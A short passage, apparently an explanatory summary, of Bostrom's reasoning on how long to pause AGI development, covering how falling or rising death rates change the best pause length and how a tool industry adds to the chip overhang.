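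Tools that saved lives would lower the death rate and so justify a longer wait. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if medicine has already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400. Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks a sudden rise in death rates around the arrival of AGI is more likely than a sudden fall. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

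A thriving tool industry would also add to the overhang, because it would keep producing advanced chips and many of its improvements to small models would probably work in large ones. A government that relied on tools to make a long delay bearable would therefore still need strict chip controls.
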